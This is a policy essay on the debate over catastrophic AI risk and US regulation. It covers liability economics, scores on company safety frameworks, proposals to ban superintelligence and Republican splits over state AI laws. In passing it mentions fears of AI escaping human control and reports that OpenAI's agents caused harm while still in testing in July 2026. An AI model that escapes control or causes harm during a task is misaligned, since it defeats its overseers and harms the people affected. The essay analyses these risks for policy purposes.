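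Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to the second prediction in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the AI Security Institute and Oxford. AI systems beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. I think this counts against the prediction but does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation is weak evidence that someone acted against their own interests.

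"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk. Such misalignment occurs when an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. The term "speculative" covers risks whose true probability may be zero, where research could establish whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurement settled whether it was on course. The paper contrasts such risks with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

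The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including the idea that one can separate out speculative risks and give them low priority. The asteroid example supports the objection. Astronomers gave YR4 urgent attention while its risk was speculative, and if later measurements had pointed to an impact, the world would have needed the remaining years to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research and early warning systems, so the disagreement is over whether governments should restrict developers before the research is finished.

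### The motives of the people who warn

In August 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported David Sacks's argument that people remain in control of AI. He is better known for attacking the people who disagree. That November, he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk (the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) to a small circle of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

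McNamee, by contrast, suspects the motives of the companies that warn of catastrophe. Companies that need to raise trillions of dollars must make their product look revolutionary, he told Woolf, and "this is why they started talking about p-doom", the slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that people who predict godlike AI present themselves as the only ones who can keep everyone safe from it. Prospect's autumn 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of debate for years and that interviewers respond with awe.

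If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, one would expect Americans to repeat the donors' fears. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the effective altruism movement to which many of the donors belong, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The poll is also weak evidence for Sacks's claim, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides their AI charities. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect people to stop making them when it no longer served their interests. But Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon were no longer selling anything for their employers when they spoke out. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused its leaders of gambling with people's lives.

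Some executives probably exaggerate the danger, and some donors certainly pay for advocacy, but this proves less than Sacks or McNamee suggests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, and an executive then issues a warning. If executives would warn 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 30% of the time when it is not, the reader's estimate should rise to about 14%. If they would warn 90% of the time in either case, because warnings impress investors, it should stay at 5%. The warning is then worthless as evidence, but the reader has no reason to think the danger less likely than before. The executives' motive also does not weaken evidence from other sources, such as a government test. Adelstein made a similar point to Roytburg about the donors, saying that their wealth is no reason to think the risk is smaller.

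### What the experts' worry is worth

The same reasoning applies to people who treat expert alarm as proof. In an older survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Prospect reports that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives his own estimate as 10% to 20%. Kaplan would presumably give a number close to zero.

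Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that none of these numbers has a sound basis. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, and poker players can calculate odds because they know what is in the deck. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or an accurate model of future ones, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their answers can differ by orders of magnitude. Selection bias is also a problem, since people who think AI could end the world have more reason than others to work on it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects that news coverage treats people in the industry as the experts and labels everyone else a skeptic.

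An ungrounded estimate of 10% is not evidence that the risk is 10% or that it is 0.01%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is small. The surveys do show that many informed people do not regard catastrophe as absurd. For a risk of this size, that may be enough to justify investigation, but it is a weak basis for any particular law.

Experts disagree about timing at least as much. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century, although the institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. 80,000 Hours thinks a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Politicians can therefore find qualified support for acting before the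 next election or for waiting a decade.

### Whether present harms should come first

Some critics want attention to go to the people AI already harms. In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly paper on risk assessment, uses the editorial as a leading example of this view. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, also in 2023. These critics can be right about priorities even if the larger danger is real, but their argument usually includes the factual claim that talk of extinction distracts people from biased algorithms and deepfakes.

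Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

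The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read five about immediate harms, one read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

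The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with p-values in brackets, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers conventionally treat a result with a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

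| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The fall in perceived impact in the second study is the only result in the direction the critics predicted. It narrowly misses the conventional cutoff for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In every group of the third study, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. The first study suggests that frightening headlines may make people slightly more worried about AI in general, which gives Sacks a little support, but this effect was weaker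 in the third study.

The experiments measure what a person thinks minutes after reading five headlines. They don't show whether a committee chairman who spends months on extinction risk has less time for hiring discrimination, or whether a foundation that funds one kind of research cuts another. To support the distraction claim for institutions, one would need to find lawmakers dropping bills on present harms as they took up catastrophic risk. There is little sign of this in Congress, which passed the Take It Down Act, against non-consensual deepfakes, in the first half of 2025 but has yet to pass a comprehensive law on frontier AI.

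### Whether delay is the bigger danger

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Sacks makes a similar argument about national competition. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he has equated the pessimists' outlook with willfully abandoning the AI race.

Andreessen's argument depends on how much delaying AI would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a year's delay would save lives on average if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 percentage points.

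Those thresholds are low compared with Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates. But the calculation works only if delay makes the world safer, and critics of delay have a serious argument against that. Kapoor and Narayanan write in the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so restricting the leading companies gains little time. They would also reject the calculation itself, since they think its probabilities have no grounding. Still, they accept that pre-release testing could give defenders time to repair their systems. Whether delay helps may therefore depend on the risk. A few months can be enough to patch a browser, but nobody knows whether they would help with controlling a superintelligence.

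Andreessen's position also fits poorly with the prediction of slow diffusion. If hospitals will take decades to reorganize around AI, then that reorganization, not the pace of model development, is delaying the benefits, and a six-month pause in development would cause fewer deaths than he supposes.

### Who has changed position

Several people who dismiss catastrophic risk have not changed their minds in 2026. LeCun and Newport restated their views in September, and the attack on Hugging Face did not change Kaplan's. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at LeCun's former employer, Meta, now says nearly the opposite. He warned in November that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself, Common Dreams reported.

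Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but shifted their emphasis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "normal" never meant mundane or predictable. In 2025 they also wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. In a later essay, written after Anthropic began sharing Mythos with selected defenders, they say that AI might upset that balance, that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They still oppose broad restrictions on what companies may release.

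The Trump administration revised its position most clearly. Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025, and a few months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House was discussing a formal government review of new models because Mythos was so good at exploiting software flaws. The officials had changed their minds about cyberattacks, where the evidence had changed most, but they could discuss pre-release review without taking a view on whether AI could escape human control.

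## What is the case for binding rules?

A politician can doubt that AI will ever escape human control and still want a binding law on frontier AI. Most arguments for such a law concern the companies' incentives. A developer collects the profits from a new model, while other people may suffer the worst of any harm it causes. The developer also knows far more about the model than any official does, and it competes with firms that may be less careful. Supporters add that some harms would be too large to repair or compensate.

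### Who pays for the harm

If a model helps someone disable a city's water supply, the residents who lose their water may never have bought anything from the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure does a good deal to limit small accidents that hurt a company's own customers, but much less to limit catastrophes that hurt outsiders. (He works for a company that insures AI risks.)

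The usual objection to binding rules is that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already makes companies pay for harm to strangers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulators act. American courts often judge carelessness by the Learned Hand formula, under which a company is liable if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies this formula to AI.

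Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its models have a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm this year. The expected harm is $50 billion, and a $20 billion safety measure would remove the risk. Society should want the measure, and under the Hand formula the developer would be negligent without it. But the developer cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If it cared only about money, it would refuse the measure, leaving it $15 billion better off in expectation.

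Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) attributes the principle to the legal economist Steven Shavell, who showed that people disregard any liability beyond what they own. In the example, the measure would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, according to Reuters. At that value, the expected loss would be only $14 billion. Victims would probably collect less than the valuation suggests, because much of a young AI company's worth lies in software and in staff who can leave.

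The figures are invented, and most real executives would be horrified to cause a disaster, whatever it cost them. But once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, the threat of damages gives them no additional reason to be careful.

Insurance could cover only part of the gap. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of property and liability cover, and that all American property and liability insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. He finds that Microsoft or Alphabet could survive a $20 billion judgment, but smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He would therefore require the major developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a jointly owned mutual insurer, which would have reason to inspect them. His earlier *Liability and Insurance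 for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power and recommends liability without proof of fault, up to a cap. The cap would weaken deterrence less than it seems to, because a company cannot pay more than it has anyway.

Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail here, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the company would buy the safety measure only if it expected another $15 billion in costs. If near misses came once a decade and the measure would prevent them too, a judge would have to award $150 billion for each modest accident because it could have been a disaster.

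Weil also concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that the method has trouble with dangers that give no warning. A court cannot easily hold a company responsible for frightening its rivals into rushing, either. By February 2026 he was also proposing insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted his talk. Since a legislature would have to enact those requirements, Weil's dispute with supporters of regulation is mainly about which binding rules to adopt.

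Victims would also have to prove their case. *Unsettled Law* points out that nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for a model with countless uses. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he adds that lawsuits take years and that fault is hard to trace when many parties helped build a system. He would make executives personally liable.

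### What only the developer knows

A developer can test a model before and after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that outsiders need both results. The first indicates how much damage someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, and the second indicates how well the safeguards work. If a model could help make a pathogen but reliably refuses to, a company might safely offer it through a monitored service, but should not let people download it.

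In early 2025, companies rarely published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google listed no tests without safeguards for Gemini 1.5, Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence, and DeepSeek's documentation for V3 contained no safety evaluation. Outside testers mostly examined only the versions with safeguards. These models are now old, but a government that relies on companies' promises still learns only what each company chooses to tell it.

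Companies can reply that detailed results would help attackers and competitors. To address this, Bowen and colleagues would require developers to report in full to approved government bodies and in less detail to the public. A harder objection is that developers themselves don't fully know what their models can do. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because a cleverer user might draw out an ability that the testers missed. Mandatory reports would give officials only the company's own incomplete knowledge, which is an improvement but may not be enough to keep anyone safe.

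### Competition and irreversible harm

A company that holds back a model for six months of extra tests loses customers to rivals that do not wait. Safety research also puts a company at a disadvantage, because it pays for results that its rivals can use. The companies' safety frameworks allow for this pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause in which Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor built equally dangerous models without them. Google DeepMind added a comparison with competitors to its framework in 2025. If one company relaxes its standards, others can follow without breaking a promise. A law that binds all of them would prevent this.

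A duty to report test results would not bind companies abroad, as people who cite China point out, but complying would take American companies very little time.

The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act early. Airlines and nuclear operators developed many of their safety practices by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues note that this method fails if the first serious accident is global or irreversible. The obvious objection is that this argument could justify banning almost any invention, since somebody can always imagine a disaster. Supporters therefore have to show that the danger is plausible and that the rule is proportionate to it, which takes much less evidence for a reporting duty than for a ban.

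### How far companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Fifteen companies signed that year and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether all sixteen had kept them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

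The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, apparently because its summary lists Palantir as scoring zero while its score table gives Palantir full marks. The next weakest was third-party reporting, at 34%, under which companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no such products and still got credit.

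A company could score low without breaking its word, because seven of the eight commitments did not require it to publish anything and it may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The study also cannot show whether the companies would have behaved differently without the promises. Its firmest result is that the public had no way to check many of the promises. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which used vague phrases such as "protecting children" and included no system for monitoring progress.

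At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Twelve did so, while six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, did not. In an evaluation first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

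The two studies cover eight companies in common.

| Company | White House promises | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (framework: Google DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for any adequate public evidence, while Stelling and colleagues compared written plans with a deliberately demanding standard. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it does a third of what it should. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

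No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and plans to prevent a loss of control scored a median of 6%. Some commitments also became weaker during the study. In February 2025, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August its framework said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind removed a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

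The frameworks have since become less voluntary. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though lawyers do not yet know what counts as a violation. This duty applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so a single fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. European regulators also accept frameworks as part of the evidence that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. But neither law prevents a company from promising less. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

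### Where to stop on the ladder

People who accept all these arguments still disagree about how strict the rules should be. Some would require only transparency, arguing that regulators do not yet know what else to require. Even a combination of the best parts of the twelve frameworks scored only 39% on measuring risk and deciding how much of it to accept, so a legislature that mandated one method today might choose a bad one. If companies have to publish their plans, officials can compare them and write stricter rules later, as California's legislators expect to do. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a transparency law must specify what evidence companies have to provide, or they will comply as vaguely as they kept their promises.

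Supporters of audits reply that self-reports are unreliable. Salesforce cited a program that pays people to find software flaws as part of meeting its White House commitments, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no credit for it because nothing showed that the program covered AI. An auditor with access to the company could have found out whether it did. The FRONTIER Act would require this kind of outside check. Auditing leaves release decisions to the company, so the government doesn't have to approve each model. But the yearly outside reviews that Anthropic promised in its 2025 framework would have checked only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe.

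Licensing appeals to people who think that harm can occur before anyone detects a problem. A thief may copy a model's weights before an auditor arrives, and officials can't recall the copy. A system can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Aguirre wants the law to treat powerful models as abnormally dangerous until their developers make a convincing case that the models are safe. However, officials can't judge that case without good tests, and supporters of transparency doubt that such tests exist. Licensing is easier to defend for biological weapons than for loss of control, because experts can at least specify what help with biological weapons they want a model to refuse.

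### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Some people would go further because they think no test would be good enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can predict when a system will become dangerous or how it will act in situations unlike its training. The worst problems may appear only once a system is too capable for people to stop. A licensing office could therefore approve a system that passed every available test and still be wrong. The researchers belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.

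The best-known appeal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Governments could lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public firmly supported it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 prominent signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute later put the total at almost 65,000 signatures.

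The signatories would agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and several researchers at the leading AI companies. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both from the American right, signed, as did Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. Prince Harry also signed (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

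The Statement's signatories may not agree on what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. On his reading, it resembles a very strict license. The permanent ban that Senator Sanders proposed a year later goes beyond the Statement, which sets conditions for lifting the prohibition.

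Critics object that governments could neither define such a ban nor enforce it. The Statement partly supports this objection, since it does not specify how to recognize superintelligence before someone builds it, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of defining superintelligence by restricting computation. Under their proposed treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone who used more than 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a hundredth of the usual American threshold. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. Governments could apply this rule, but it would forbid many models that are far from superintelligence.

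To enforce it, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Even perfect control of chips would not be enough, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that had needed 10^24 operations would need about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level that requires monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. They also accept that governments could misuse the treaty's surveillance powers, but think letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be more dangerous.

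The treaty's largest weakness is political. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to halt together, and they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They suggest that countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

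## Why are Republicans divided?

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, yet they twice failed to pass a ban on state AI laws. The Trump administration wanted companies to build AI quickly and under few rules. Many Republican senators, governors and activists objected, even though they supported Trump on most other subjects. Their main concern was usually children, jobs, religion or their states' powers, and seldom catastrophic risk.

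### The administration's doctrine

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website lists the repeal under "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" national policy. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever hindered the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

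Vice President Vance explained the policy to foreign governments in February at a summit in Paris, part of the series that began at Bletchley. He told them he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. His line about "hand-wringing" makes the speech sound more dismissive than it was. Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that Vance also said he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

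The government also kept testing models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Biden-era AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but did not mention loss of control.

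The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July, says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It argues that because American models lead the field, any danger in them shows what foreign adversaries will soon have. It therefore calls for the renamed center to test frontier models "in partnership with" the developers, which leaves companies free to decline.

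The plan was stricter with biology laboratories. Any institution that takes federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check who their customers are, and officials wanted to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Someone who used a chatbot to design a pathogen might well need to buy DNA from one of these suppliers, so the rule could prevent an attack whichever model the attacker used. But it would apply to laboratories and their suppliers, and would place no new obligation on AI developers.

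Officials addressed loss of control only indirectly. They conceded that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and they proposed research on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and on methods of controlling AI. They justified this research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. An administration can fund such work without believing that an AI system might escape its operators' control.

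### The fight over state laws

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws entered Congress as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the large tax-and-spending bill of 2025. Woolf reports that its supporters drew so little attention to it that most opposition arose only after the House passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no.

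The moratorium was part of a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. But each provision of a budget bill has to affect the budget directly, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. The Texas Tribune reported that a state could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years.

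The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at stake. Split evenly among the fifty states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, which a state that wanted its own AI laws could easily forgo. An even share of the broadband money would be $840 million, which would be much harder to give up.

Four Republican senators led the opposition to the provision: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky. If all 47 Democrats voted with them, they had the 51 votes needed to remove it.

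Republican state officials made it politically easier for Republicans in Congress to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders. They endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to support a provision "that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". In Texas, State Senator Angela Paxton complained that the moratorium would undo child-protection laws the state had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. She told Woolf that she still wanted Texas to regulate lightly.

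Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have cut the moratorium to five years and added limited exemptions. Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. At about one in the morning on 1 July, the Senate took up an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell to remove the moratorium, which passed 99 to 1. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which favors safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realized "the votes weren't there". Most of the moratorium's supporters must have voted to remove it.

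### From the defense bill to the March framework

Three weeks after the vote, the administration took a more respectful tone toward the states but pursued a policy close to the one Cruz had just failed to put into law. Officials wrote in the action plan that the federal government should let states pass "prudent laws" that did not hold back innovation too much, but on the same page they asked agencies to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules.

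By November Trump was calling for a single federal standard. Supporters of preemption tried to add a limit on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. The bill is exempt from the budget test but needs Democratic votes in the Senate. The attempt failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

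On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump used the means available to him:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose any remaining broadband money not meant for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
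- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law, but they could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure, or a state's own use of AI.

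Trump's order does not discuss catastrophic risk. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers. But the order could still affect safety laws for frontier developers, because he asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, though the courts would have to decide whether it violates the First Amendment.

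The advisers' recommendations came out on 20 March 2026 (White House, 2026). They ask Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. They also ask Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Only one of the more than two dozen recommendations mentions frontier models. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand what the models can do and plan for any concerns, in consultation with the developers.

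Congress could have followed this advice fully by overriding most of SB 53 without imposing any federal duty on developers in its place. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that welcomed the framework as a baseline for negotiations, called it incomplete on company transparency.

### The camps and their reasons

Mitchell (2026) described the competing groups in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. One of her sources, Tim Estes, said more than 80% of Trump's base sided against the "tech accelerationist crowd". He cited no poll in the article, and he founded a company that sells safer internet access for children. The groups overlap, and Hawley belongs to at least two of them.

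**Investors and libertarians** want the fewest rules. They include David Sacks; his deputy Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm; and Senator Ted Cruz. They fear losing to China and holding back a young industry, and Sacks openly rejects the case for catastrophic risk. Cruz's SANDBOX Act, the 2025 bill on waivers from federal regulations, fits this outlook. It would help frontier developers less than companies that sell AI in medicine or finance, since there are hardly any federal rules on frontier safety to waive. Cruz has himself voiced alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue", and in June 2025 an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, planned advertisements to remind conservatives of this.

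**Populists** distrust AI companies and worry about jobs. Bannon told Mitchell that Trump was losing support among young Americans because AI was keeping them out of administrative and entry-level technology jobs. Bannon's ally Joe Allen, a writer who appears on his podcast, thinks AI cannot yet replace many workers but wants states to "throw sand in the gears" before it can. Hawley is also concerned about electricity bills and chatbots that harm children.

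**Defenders of state powers** have the least to say about AI itself. Sanders and her fellow governors objected to losing authority, and Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted to keep his state's power to protect political speech online. Paxton's preference for light regulation suggests that some of them would use that authority sparingly. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) notes that Blackburn opposed limits on state laws when Congress had nothing to put in their place. A strong enough federal law could therefore satisfy her, but it might not satisfy a governor who objects to preemption on principle.

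**Religious conservatives** base their views on human dignity. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave people a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Allen calls the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Unlike arguments about danger, this objection would apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence. Others are milder. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies asked for a council of religious Americans to advise the administration.

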